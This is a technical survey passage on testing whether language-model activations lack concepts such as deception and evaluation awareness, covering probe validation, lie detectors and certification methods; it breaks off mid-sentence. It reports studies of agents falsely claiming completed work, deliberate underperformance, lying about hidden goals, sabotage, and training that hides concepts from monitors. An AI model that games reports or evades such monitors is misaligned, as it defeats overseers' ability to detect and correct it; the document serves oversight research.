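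*PRISM* (2026) studies interventions on the activations of models that call tools. After the results were known, a reviewer suggested a margin of seven points, and all five comparisons passed. The paper labels this analysis exploratory and notes that nobody had independently established seven points as negligible.

Another practice is to report the smallest margin at which the data would have passed. Zhang and Yang (*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, 2026) do this in a study of how AI reviewers' scores change when a new model version replaces an old one. They call the results exclusion bounds, because a margin taken from the data shows only which effects the data exclude. In one replication with 33 research proposals, the estimated effect was −0.08 standard deviations and the bound was 0.43. They consider the result inconclusive because the bound is wider than any margin they could defend.

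### A very tight bound on the wrong thing

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, reports an exclusion bound on AUROC far tighter than 0.02. Ferrara altered activations inside language models and then asked the models whether anything in their computation had changed. In sham runs, the models got the same question with nothing altered. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs from two models, the AUROC of the models' answers was about 0.5007. The data exclude departures from chance larger than 0.0011 at the 5% level, and larger than 0.0015 at the 0.01% level. A related measure of discrimination, $d'$, differed significantly from zero on the same data, so someone using an ordinary significance test would have concluded that the models could detect the alteration.

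The variance formula gives a standard error of about 0.004 for this many pairs, but the bound implies one of about 0.0002, probably because the answers hardly varied. In another set of runs, Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed, and Mistral-7B answered that something had changed about nine times in ten, whether or not anything had. Identical answers count as ties, and each tie contributes exactly one half to the AUROC. A probe that gives every prompt the same score would therefore have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 and a standard error of zero, so it would pass at any margin with any number of prompts.

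Yet linear probes on the activations detected the alteration with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. Even Qwen's stated confidence in its answers separated altered from sham runs, with an AUROC of 0.647. Ferrara therefore limits the null result to the yes-or-no answers. The bound also covers only sampling error. Ferrara dropped pairs with an unreadable answer, and counting those answers as reports of no change instead moves $d'$ from 0.0039 to −0.122.

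Trained probes can also be consistently wrong. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, used linear probes to predict a language model's errors beyond what its confidence reveals. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, probes trained on fewer than about 400,000 tokens gave low readings that varied little between runs. With more than about 540,000 tokens, the readings rose to the level typical of other models.

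Carmichael also reports that across ten models, when training is matched, probes with a hidden layer are equivalent to linear ones within 0.03 in correlation, a margin based on how much readings vary between layers. But when Carmichael tuned the training settings of the hidden-layer probes, they beat the linear ones by more than 0.03 in six of the seven models with a clear signal.

### Testing distances instead of probes

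Distance correlation avoids the choice of a probe. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (2008) introduces it as a number between 0 and 1 that is zero only if two variables are independent. For a yes-or-no label, it depends on whether prompts with different labels have activations that are farther apart than prompts with the same label. It is zero exactly when

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X_1 - X_0\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X_1 - X_1'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X_0 - X_0'\rVert = 0,$$

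where $X_1$ and $X_1'$ are the activations of two random tests, and $X_0$ and $X_0'$ those of two random ordinary prompts.

Dette and Kroll (2024), in *Detecting practically significant dependencies in infinite dimensional data via distance correlations*, argue that exact independence is rare and that researchers should test whether a dependence is large enough to matter. Their main test supports the claim that the distance correlation is above a threshold $\Delta$. The reversed version supports the claim that it is below. The developer computes the distance correlation on the first 5% of the sample, the first 10%, and so on, and combines the fluctuations into a single number $V$. If $\hat R$ is the value for the whole sample, the developer can claim approximate independence at the 5% level when

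$$\frac{\hat R - \Delta}{V} < -9.89.$$

The 5% error rate holds in the limit of large samples if extreme activations are rare enough and the true distance correlation is not exactly zero. In Dette and Kroll's simulations, the reversed test rarely certified wrongly but needed larger samples to certify at all.

Samples can bound distance correlation from above because it depends only on average distances between a few prompts at a time. For the same reason, it may be low even when the activations contain a lot of information about the label. In 4,096 whitened dimensions, nearly all activations are about the same distance apart, and a gap between the group averages hardly changes those distances. In the Gaussian example, the distance correlation is roughly $D^2/256$, using Dette and Kroll's definition, which squares the original 2008 measure. There, when the distance correlation is 0.01, the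 best linear direction has an AUROC of 0.87. If the labels come from a large lookup table of coin tosses, the distance correlation is close to zero even though the activation determines the label.

### Forty layers

A developer will usually have probes for many layers and want to claim that all of their scores are negligible. Every probe then has to pass its test at the 5% level, but the developer doesn't need to correct for the number of tests. If one layer's true AUROC is outside the margin, the developer wrongly certifies the model only if that layer's probe still passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other probes to pass too can only make certification harder, however the results for different layers are related.

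Requiring every test to pass reduces power. If each of 40 tests has an 80% chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that all pass is about 0.01%. Results from the same prompts are usually correlated, which raises that chance, but the developer can also plan for the worst case by using enough prompts that each test has at most a 0.5% chance of failing. The chance that any of the 40 fails is then at most 20%. At a margin of 0.02, this takes about 8,300 prompts of each kind instead of 3,600.

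Separate claims about each layer do need a correction for multiple testing. If all 40 layers were exactly at the margin, an average of two would pass the test by chance, and a developer who reported only those two would mislead readers. *PRISM* makes five separate equivalence claims, so it uses 98% intervals instead of 90%, which keeps the chance of any false claim at 5%.

Passing 40 tests, or even 4,000, shows that the score is negligible only for the probes on the list. A probe that nobody trained, or one that combines two layers, could still have a score that is not negligible.

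### Why this cannot rescue mutual information

An equivalence test for mutual information would need only one side, because mutual information cannot be negative. To certify that it is below 0.01 bits, the developer would have to reject the hypothesis that it is 0.01 bits or more, which means finding a valid 95% upper confidence bound below 0.01 bits. For continuous activations, any bound that is valid for every distribution is close to 1 bit about 95% of the time, even on pure noise. A valid test would therefore have only about a 5% chance of certifying a model whose activations contain no information about the label, and it may be just as likely to certify a model whose activations determine the label.

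A margin of error around a neural estimator's output is not enough to show that a probe's score is negligible, because a critic that has learned nothing returns 0.000 ± 0.000 and would pass at any margin.

Assumptions can supply the missing upper bound. In the Gaussian model with equal covariances, the mutual information with a balanced label is at most $D^2/8$ nats. An estimate of zero from 60,000 prompts of each kind would then limit the mutual information to about 0.0009 bits, for the whole activation and every kind of probe. This bound is possible because the Gaussian assumption rules out lookup tables, which samples alone cannot do. The 0.002-bit bound from the table of binned scores doesn't need that assumption, but it covers only the information about the label in the four bins.

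## Checking the probe on deception and evaluation awareness

An equivalence test can certify that a probe's score is negligible even if the probe could never have found the concept. The developer therefore needs positive controls, which are cases known to contain the concept. If the probe scores high on these and low on the model under review, the low score is some evidence that the model lacks the concept. Controls are hard to find for deception and evaluation awareness, the two concepts people most want to rule out, because nobody can look up whether a model meant to deceive or noticed that it was being tested.

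### When is a false statement a lie?

A positive control for deception is an output that researchers can confidently label as deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers do not yet have such examples of strategic deception. The paper defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

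Checking for deception is difficult because the same behaviour can have very different causes. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. Only the poker player is being strategic. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably closer to the opossum, since it may have learned a response to a name without trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it came to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. The model could be hiding its reasons, but they think it more likely that it picked up a habit.

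Models trained to be honest rarely deceive without encouragement, so most test cases use prompts that encourage it. A model told to play a secret service agent may just be following instructions in what it takes to be fiction. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so a statement that contradicts its usual answer may be sincere. If a probe does not flag such a case, the probe may have failed or the case may be wrongly labeled as deceptive.

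More hopeful researchers set intent aside and ask only whether a model states something it believes to be false. They argue that experiments can establish what the model believes about many factual statements. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) accept any of three kinds of evidence for a belief. The conversation may contain clear evidence of the fact, such as a tool's output. The model may reliably give the answer when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. Or it may have done well in training that required learning the fact. Smith and colleagues also consider this narrower target, and expect it to help but to run into mostly similar problems.

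Labels for this narrower target are still noisy. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked models questions neutrally and then under pressure, and treated contradictions as candidate lies. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full information about the truth, about a quarter of the labels changed. If a random quarter of the labels in each class are wrong, even a perfect detector has an AUROC of only 0.75, and the developer may blame the probe for the label errors.

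Checking beliefs is also circular, as *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out. Showing that a model lied requires showing that it believed otherwise, which is already a form of lie detection. The controls can therefore include only lies that some existing method can expose in at least one setting, but a developer who wants to rule out deception is most worried about the lies that no method exposes.

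### Probes trained on instructed lies

Much of the work on deception probes builds on Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B simple factual statements, once with an instruction to be honest and once to be deceptive, and trained a linear probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. They tested the probe in more realistic settings, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation, and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues later found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

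The difference matters more for absence than for presence. If a probe catches a share $d$ of deceptive responses and flags a share $f$ of honest ones, a response that it does not flag is less likely to be deceptive. By Bayes' rule, the odds of deception fall by a factor of

$$\frac{1-f}{1-d}.$$

With $f$ = 1%, this factor is about 25 for a detection rate of 96%, but only 3.7 for 73.2%. A null reading is therefore nearly seven times weaker as evidence than it would be at the original 96%.

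The probe may also detect things other than deception. It reacts more to honest responses in the deception scenarios than to ordinary chat, and Apollo Research suggests that it may partly detect text about deception. It also flagged honest confessions of earlier lies.

The instruction used to train such a probe strongly affects what it can find. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), varying the instruction, the layer, the training facts and the choice of tokens. The instruction explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the layer explained 2.7%. On one dataset of lies about known facts, the default instruction gave an AUROC of 0.374, and an instruction about lying under pressure raised it to 0.697.

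They picked the best instruction for each dataset after seeing the results, so 0.697 is an upper limit. Someone trying to rule out deception in general would not know which kind of deception to match. Probes trained and tested on examples from the same dataset did far better, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. In those nine, the activations clearly separated honest from deceptive responses, though possibly because of some difference other than deception.

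### A denial that only one probe caught

Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, contains a clear case of misleading null readings. In one of its seven datasets, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has given the answer elsewhere. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one of the benchmark's own detectors, a probe trained on the benchmark itself, found these lies. If the labels are correct, the other probes' null readings were wrong.

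A developer could easily misread such a result. For Llama-3.3-70B, the benchmark's standard probe had an AUROC of 0.12, which is as informative as 0.88 because reversing the scores turns one into the other. A probe trained the same way at the model's middle layer ranked the lies well, but it flagged no lies at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers, so a developer who only counted flagged lies would have reported zero.

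It is also unclear whether the successful probe detected lying itself. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, and checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies that said "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. They also scored 1,000 random directions as a chance baseline. On Llama's identical replies, directions built from honest and deceptive role-play did no better than random ones.

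They had more success with a direction that targets knowledge. To build it, they compared questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, and followed every question with the same scripted denial. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. Activations can therefore contain a signal that distinguishes lies from honest denials even when the text does not, but whether a probe finds it depends on the model.

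### Clues in the transcript

If a positive control contains obvious clues in its text, a probe can pass by detecting those clues. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for deliberate underperformance, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and bias. Removing tokens that reveal the behaviour, such as the system prompt or the model's stated reasoning, lowered the AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. For models trained to underperform without ever mentioning it, the AUROC was 0.51, compared with 0.89 on unfiltered text. For bias, the figures were 0.58 and 0.74. A developer who validated the underperformance probe on the unfiltered text would have seen it do very well on the positive control, but a null result from that probe would be almost worthless as evidence that a model was not underperforming.

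Cooney and colleagues tried to build controls with verified beliefs and uninformative answers. They trained 13 model organisms, which are models that researchers give some property in order to study it. Each one reasons openly about a hidden behaviour but denies it in its answer. One of them believes that the user is female, uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, and says that it has no information about the user's gender when asked. Its reasoning is the evidence that the denial is a lie. Cooney and colleagues found little such evidence for seven earlier families of model organisms, so some probes may have failed on those because there was no lie to find.

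They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so chance is 0.5. When ordinary models lied on instruction, the median for detectors that don't read the reasoning was between 0.81 and 0.85. Across 31 models, such lies also tended to be easier to detect in more capable models. On the model organisms, the two earlier methods, an Apollo-style probe and a classifier based on output probabilities, fell to 0.52 and 0.50. A new probe that reads activations after a follow-up question about lying reached 0.65. Another model that read the reasoning reached 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected organisms whose beliefs show in their reasoning.

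They distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The modest hope, which they consider plausible, is that detectors will help auditors alongside other tools. The ambitious hope is that detectors will support claims of absence, such as "this model does not believe it has this goal", with at least 95% confidence. They conclude that this is well out of reach for current methods.

### Misleading without lying

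Even a perfect lie detector would miss deception that uses only true statements. For example, someone asked what hippos eat could mislead by replying that most African predators hunt antelope and zebras. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, wrote answers to 97 such questions that were honest, false, or true but misleading, and ran them through three models. Probes trained to separate true from false statements then classified the models' activations.

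On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on isolated statements flagged 83.5% of the lies, 53.6% of the misleading truths and 22.7% of the honest answers. When Berger trained and tested the probe on short dialogues, it again flagged 83.5% of the lies, but it flagged 74.2% of the misleading truths and 7.2% of the honest answers. Dialogue also raised detection of misleading truths in the other two models, although Gemma's probe still flagged lies significantly more often than misleading truths. The models were given prepared answers, so the experiment measures how probes respond to misleading text. A model that is itself trying to mislead may have different activations.

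### A high AUROC with few detections

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as email and shopping, while some pressure interfered with the work. An automated judge compared each agent's report with the record of its actions. One agent used up its query quota without deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted all the ones the user wanted gone.

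A linear probe for such false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 1% of neutral turns, it detected only 18.9% of the runs that contained a false claim. It detected 56.8% of them when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, and all of them at 5%. The AUROC is still high because it averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, so performance at rates below 1% adds at most 0.01 to it. At the strictest threshold, a null reading lowers the odds of a false claim by a factor of only about 1.2.

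The detection rates are rough because only 37 runs contained false claims, and 18.9% is seven of them. Gemini produced the runs, but Zhang and colleagues replayed the text through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed that model's activations. The probe therefore had no access to anything Gemini represented but did not write down, so the experiment tests how well the probe reads evidence in a transcript.

### The same denial from two models

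Some of these failures came from particular probes and their training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of situation, half of them containing a statement that the model should know to be false from the conversation or from common knowledge. They trained several probes on these transcripts, including a small transformer that reads six layers and all the tokens of the final exchange. To test an agent, they add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and fill in the answer, once as yes and once as no. They then take the difference between the probe's two scores, which cancels anything in the context that raises both.

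They used this method on agents that were secretly pursuing a second task alongside the user's. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two test environments for sabotage. The strongest language-model monitors that saw only the agents' actions reached 0.977 and 0.976, but cost much more. More training data generally improved the probes' results on SHADE-Arena.

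A hidden-goal experiment comes closer to providing the evidence needed to support a claim of absence. Two model organisms deny having a certain goal, and one of them is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure, and the probe still separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. With a threshold chosen on the same kind of data it was trained on, the probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. At those rates, if the probe doesn't flag a denial, the odds that it is a lie fall by a factor of about 16.

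Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in the same setting a few months earlier. A developer would therefore have been wrong to cite their near-chance results as evidence that the activations lacked the information. No one has yet tested the newer probe on a goal that researchers did not plant in the model. Its training data are also largely artificial, and other models wrote nearly all of the transcripts.

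In a study on Anthropic's alignment blog, Hopkins and colleagues trained lie detectors without probing activations. They fine-tuned language models to answer whether they had lied, using half of the available lie types. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but only reached 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Detectors trained on other lies almost never recognised deliberate underperformance. The lies were detectable, since prompting a larger model, Qwen3-235B, gave an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Even with an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar lies, a fine-tuned detector's failure to flag an answer would be poor evidence that the answer contained no new type of lie.

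### Tests that the model never mentions

A developer studying evaluation awareness knows which prompts come from a test but not which ones the model recognises as a test. What the model writes is a poor guide to this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When asked after an interaction, version 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and version 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share in which the model brought up testing without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so tracking only spontaneous remarks would have suggested that awareness was falling.

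The six models studied by Heidari and colleagues also rarely mentioned testing, although a probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all of them. The probe's score barely predicted which outputs would mention testing. For every model, the highest mutual information between the score and such mentions was within about 0.006 nats of what a random direction gave. A model's failure to mention testing therefore does not show that its activations lack the distinction. But a probe that separates benchmark prompts from user prompts may be detecting their format, in which case a null result on prompts in other formats is no evidence that the model lacks the concept of being tested.

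Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, demonstrated this on Llama-3.1-8B. One probe learned from the usual contrast between benchmark questions and casual user requests. Another learned from data that also included tests in conversational form and user requests rewritten as benchmark questions. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

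| Prompts | Usual training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational tests | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe would pass a positive control made of benchmark questions but detect none of the conversational tests. The balanced probe looks much better, but its training data came from the same four sources as its test data. The conversational tests were all opening lines from a single dataset of dialogues, so the probe may have learned to recognise that dataset. Neither probe classified any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench, two safety benchmarks, as a test. Either the model did not recognise these prompts as tests, or it did and neither probe could detect this.

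Format affects a model's answers as well. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open-weight models to classify transcripts as tests or real use. The best AUROC was 0.714, but only 0.622 on Devbunova's prompts, where format and purpose vary independently. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508. In another experiment, rewording questions about whether a prompt comes from testing or deployment lowered Gemma's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the new wording. A model's answers can therefore fail to reflect a distinction that its activations still contain.

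Nayan and colleagues take this as evidence that the representation does not depend on format. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that. In the same set of 400 questions, the test half is artificial multiple-choice questions and the other half is real user requests. A direction built to contain no information about evaluation still reproduces a substantial part of the published probe scores. The probe that still worked after rewriting could have relied on surface differences that the rewriting did not remove.

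Noël's main experiment varied the wording a prompt uses to announce a test or ordinary use. Pairing six versions of each gave 36 probe directions per model, all built from the same task text. Across four Qwen models, the probe's score rose with model size under one choice of wording (correlation 0.94) and fell under another (−0.82). Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the score. Two directions built with the same wording but different tasks were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9995), while the average similarity between directions built with different wordings was about 0.37.

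Adding more test questions with the same wording does little to make a comparison between models reliable. Noël estimates a reliability coefficient of 0.018, where 1 would be a perfect measurement. Unlimited test questions would raise it only to 0.021, whereas unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. A low reading from one wording may therefore reflect the wording more than the model.

### A model that marks the tests it recognises

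Donnelly and colleagues built a positive control that supplies the missing label. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it to stop discussing tests in its reasoning but keep the sign in its answers. On HarmBench, the sign appeared in 5.0% of answers by default, in 94.3% when the system prompt told the model it was being evaluated, and in none when the prompt told it that it was not.

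They then tried to predict the sign from the activations preceding it, using ten linear probes built on the original model. The best probe, trained on reasoning in which the original model mentions testing, had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts. It reached 0.794 on real user conversations but was at chance on two sets designed to study evaluation awareness. Its score of 0.850 on the remaining set means little, because the first word of those prompts alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The median of 0.661 is also probably somewhat too high, because it comes from the best of ten probes at the most favourable of eleven positions.

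Probes built from contrasting prompts did worse, with medians from 0.45 to 0.56. One, built from the same sixteen prompt pairs as Heidari and colleagues' probe, had a median of 0.485. Adding its direction to the activations still raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.2%. The intervention changed six layers while each reading came from one, but a developer who saw only the readings would have had no reason to suspect that the direction affects the model's behaviour.

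The section sign is an imperfect label. It tracks the cues of exam-like questions much more closely than those of suspicious requests. On tasks with tools, its rate stays below 7% even when the prompt announces an evaluation. The model may therefore have recognised some tests without marking its answers, which would lower the AUROC of even a perfect probe. The model may also recognise a test only after the point where the probe reads.

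Two methods that turn activations into words were similarly unreliable. The Jacobian Lens, which estimates which words an activation makes more likely later on, had a median AUROC of 0.717 in its best version. Activation Oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, reached 0.632. Both performed at chance on one of the four sets of prompts. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested reliably predicts the sign.

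### How to run a positive control

These failures suggest that a developer's controls should involve the same concept as the claim, the same reasons for the model to show it, and the same format. If the claim is that a coding agent does not conceal sabotage, instructed lies about trivia are a poor control. The developer needs long coding sessions with tool calls, in which some agents conceal sabotage and others honestly report similar work. Where possible, the honest and deceptive cases should end in the same words, as in the comparison of identical denials. For evaluation awareness, the controls should include casual tests and exam-like requests from real users, each in many wordings.

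The developer should freeze the probe, layer, token positions and threshold before scoring the controls, and exclude some types of control from the training data entirely. A second probe, trained on the controls, is a useful separate check. If it succeeds where the frozen probe fails, the controls contain a signal that the frozen probe misses. If it also fails, the label may be wrong, or the signal may be too hard for that kind of probe to detect.

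Passing on full-strength controls shows only that the probe can find a strong signal. To find its limit, the developer can take matched pairs of prompts with and without the concept and move each activation only part of the way from the version without it to the version with it. Suppose the probe's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the full-strength AUROC is 0.98. The average scores are then 2.9 standard deviations apart, and the AUROC for a signal weakened to a fraction $a$ of its strength is

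$$A(a) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2.9\,a}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

With 200 prompts of each kind, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting an AUROC of about 0.572. Solving for $a$, the signal's strength relative to the controls, gives 0.09, so the developer can report that the test would probably have found a signal 9% as strong as in the controls. Activations with an artificially weakened signal may be unlike any that the model produces. Weakening the hints in the prompts is more natural, but it does not give the signal's strength as a simple number.

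Deception may also be strong but rare, so the developer also needs to test a large sample of honest responses with a few full-strength controls mixed in. At a known false-alarm rate of 1%, 10,000 honest responses produce about 100 alarms, give or take 10. The developer needs about 25 extra alarms for an 80% chance of noticing the difference. A probe that catches 73.2% of deceptive responses produces that many when about 0.35% of the responses are deceptive, while one that catches 18.9% needs 1.4% to be deceptive. Even with the better probe, detecting a rate of 100 in a million this way would take about 12 million responses. Reading the flagged responses can lower that number if a reader can tell which alarms are real, but this is not always possible because honest and deceptive denials can be identical.

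Every null reading should be reported with the smallest signal the probe found for each type of control, because an average can hide a type that the probe misses entirely. That value provides little information about triggers missing from the sample, and it cannot replace a margin based on harm. Training can also hide a concept in a model's activations from monitors, so a probe that passes on controls from ordinary models may still fail on a model trained in that way.

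## Changing the representation so that absence can be proved

Positive controls cover only the encodings that the developer thought to test. A developer who can modify the model can instead replace the activations with a representation so limited that there is a provable ceiling on what any reader could learn about the concept, even a reader that has memorised a lookup table. This can be done by sorting the activations into a few cells or by adding heavy noise. The proof covers only the new representation. It doesn't apply to any part of the model that still reads the original activations, which may still contain the full bit.

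### Sixty-four cells

Suppose the developer assigns every activation to one of 64 cells and passes on only the cell's number. With so few distinct values, repeats are common and samples can give an upper bound. Let $p_1(i)$ be the share of test prompts that land in cell $i$, and $p_0(i)$ the share of ordinary prompts. The total variation distance between the two groups is

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{64} |p_1(i) - p_0(i)|.$$

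It is 0 if the shares agree in every cell and 1 if no cell contains both kinds of prompt. The best possible reader guesses "test" in exactly those cells where $p_1(i)$ is larger. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on tests and its accuracy on ordinary prompts, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i} \max\big(p_1(i), p_0(i)\big) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathrm{TV}}{2}.$$

The developer has to estimate the shares, say from 50,000 prompts of each kind. For one kind of prompt and one set of cells, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured share is too low by $t$ or more to $e^{-2nt^2}$. There are $2^{64}$ sets of cells. To cover all of them with an error probability of 2.5% for each kind of prompt, the developer needs

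$$t = \sqrt{\frac{64\ln 2 + \ln 40}{2n}} \approx 0.022.$$

The allowance for both kinds together is 0.044. If the measured distance is 0.02, then with 95% confidence the true distance is at most 0.064, and no classifier using only the cell number can exceed about 53% balanced accuracy.

This allowance is larger than an upper bound needs. As with the ceiling for logistic probes, Hoeffding's inequality only has to cover the reader that is best for the true distribution, which here means a single set of cells. The allowance then shrinks to $\sqrt{\ln 20/n} \approx 0.008$, and the cap on balanced accuracy falls to 51.4%. The measured distance of 0.02 is not a sign of a leak, because two groups drawn from the same even distribution over 64 cells would measure about 0.02 apart on average with this many prompts. The formula is useless on the original activations, because nearly every prompt would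 have a cell to itself and the measured distance would be 1.

The cap also limits behaviour. If a later component sees only the cell number and its own random numbers, the probability of any action differs between tests and ordinary prompts by at most the total variation distance. A component that never misbehaves in tests could therefore misbehave on at most 2.8% of ordinary prompts. That is still a high rate, and lowering the cap to 0.01% with this formula would take nearly four billion prompts of each kind.

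The developer must choose the cells using data separate from the sample on which the distance is measured, because cells chosen to look balanced on a sample make the distance measured on it too low. An overfitted probe is safe by comparison, since it makes a ceiling too high.

### FARE's certificate

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023), in *FARE*, developed a certificate of this kind to prevent discrimination. In their setting, a data owner alters records before sharing them and wants to guarantee that no classifier trained on the altered records can treat two groups very differently. They measure unfairness as the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions, which cannot exceed the total variation distance. The method works as follows:

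1. Train a decision tree on a training set. Its splits favour leaves where the outcome of interest is predictable but the two groups are evenly mixed. Each of the $k$ leaves is a cell, and one typical record replaces every record in it.
2. Bound each group's share of the whole population. The training set will do for this, because these shares don't depend on the tree.
3. Count the two groups in each cell on a validation set that played no part in building the tree. Compute upper confidence bounds on each group's share of the cell, dividing the permitted error probability among the cells so that all the bounds hold together.
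4. Combine these bounds into a cap on the best adversary's balanced accuracy,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} p(i)\,\max\left(\frac{q_i(0)}{2q(0)},\; \frac{q_i(1)}{2q(1)}\right),$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of records in cell $i$, $q_i(0)$ and $q_i(1)$ are the groups' shares within the cell, and $q(0)$ and $q(1)$ are their shares overall. A third dataset supplies the average over cells, with an allowance from Hoeffding's inequality.

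5. If the cap is $S^*$, the certificate is $2S^* - 1$. It holds with 95% confidence for every classifier, without assumptions about the distribution.

Jovanović and colleagues tested this on Health, a medical dataset with age as the sensitive attribute, and ACSIncome, a US income dataset with sex as the sensitive attribute. On one set of altered Health records, a classifier was 79.3% accurate, and its rates of positive predictions differed by 26.2 percentage points between the groups. The certified upper bound on this difference was 39.1 points. They then trained 24 other classifiers on the same records, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and the difference was below 39.1 points for all of them. The best accuracy they reached with altered records was at most 1.5 points below the accuracy with the originals. On ACSIncome, certificates were tighter for the whole country than for California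 alone, which has less data.

A certificate of 39.1 points is weak evidence of absence, since it allows an adversary to identify the age group with a balanced accuracy of up to 69.6%. Tighter certificates reduce predictive accuracy more. Health representations reused to predict one group of medical conditions gave 74.4% accuracy with a certificate of 55 points and 69.5% with a certificate of 12 points. The second certificate caps the adversary's balanced accuracy at 56%, which is closer to what a claim of absence needs.

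### Burying the activations in noise

Noise can give a ceiling without any labelled data. Suppose the developer adds independent Gaussian noise with variance $s^2$ to each number in the activation $X$ and passes on only the noisy version $\tilde X$. If $S$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $\mathbf{I}$ the identity matrix, then

$$I(X;\tilde X) \le \frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(\mathbf{I} + \frac{S}{s^2}\right).$$

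The noisy activation has covariance $S + s^2\mathbf{I}$, and the Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with that covariance. Subtracting the noise's entropy from that Gaussian's entropy gives the bound. By the data processing inequality, the noisy activation cannot contain more information about the label than about the original activation, so the same bound applies to the label.

If the model limits the length of every activation to $R$ before adding the noise, the bound is at most $R^2/(2s^2)$ nats whatever the distribution, so the developer doesn't have to estimate $S$. This proof of absence rules out lookup tables and needs no samples, critic or probe.

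The price is extreme. Suppose the activation has 4,096 uncorrelated dimensions, each with variance $v$, and the developer wants a ceiling of 0.01 nats. Then

$$\frac{4{,}096}{2}\ln\left(1+\frac{v}{s^2}\right) = 0.01, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{s^2}{v} \approx 205{,}000.$$

The noise needs about 200,000 times the variance of the signal, or about 450 times its standard deviation.

Adding enough noise to prove absence removes so much other information because the formula limits information about everything, not only about the concept. Specifying a single token takes about 17 bits (11.8 nats), which is more than a thousand times a limit of 0.01 nats. If the developer reduces the noise enough to let one token's worth of information through, the limit on information about the concept rises to 17 bits, which is useless because the concept's label contains at most one bit. Adding noise only in the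 direction that seems to encode the concept would not prove absence unless the developer already knew that no other direction encodes it.

The noise also has to limit the total information from repeated readings. If a model reads 1,000 token positions, each revealing at most 0.01 nats, the total could reach 10 nats. Keeping the total at 0.01 nats would require increasing the noise variance another thousandfold.

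### Removing one concept

Cells and noise hide the concept by hiding almost everything else. Concept erasure tries to remove a single concept and keep the rest. The method that *LEACE* introduces, also called LEACE, edits each activation with the formula

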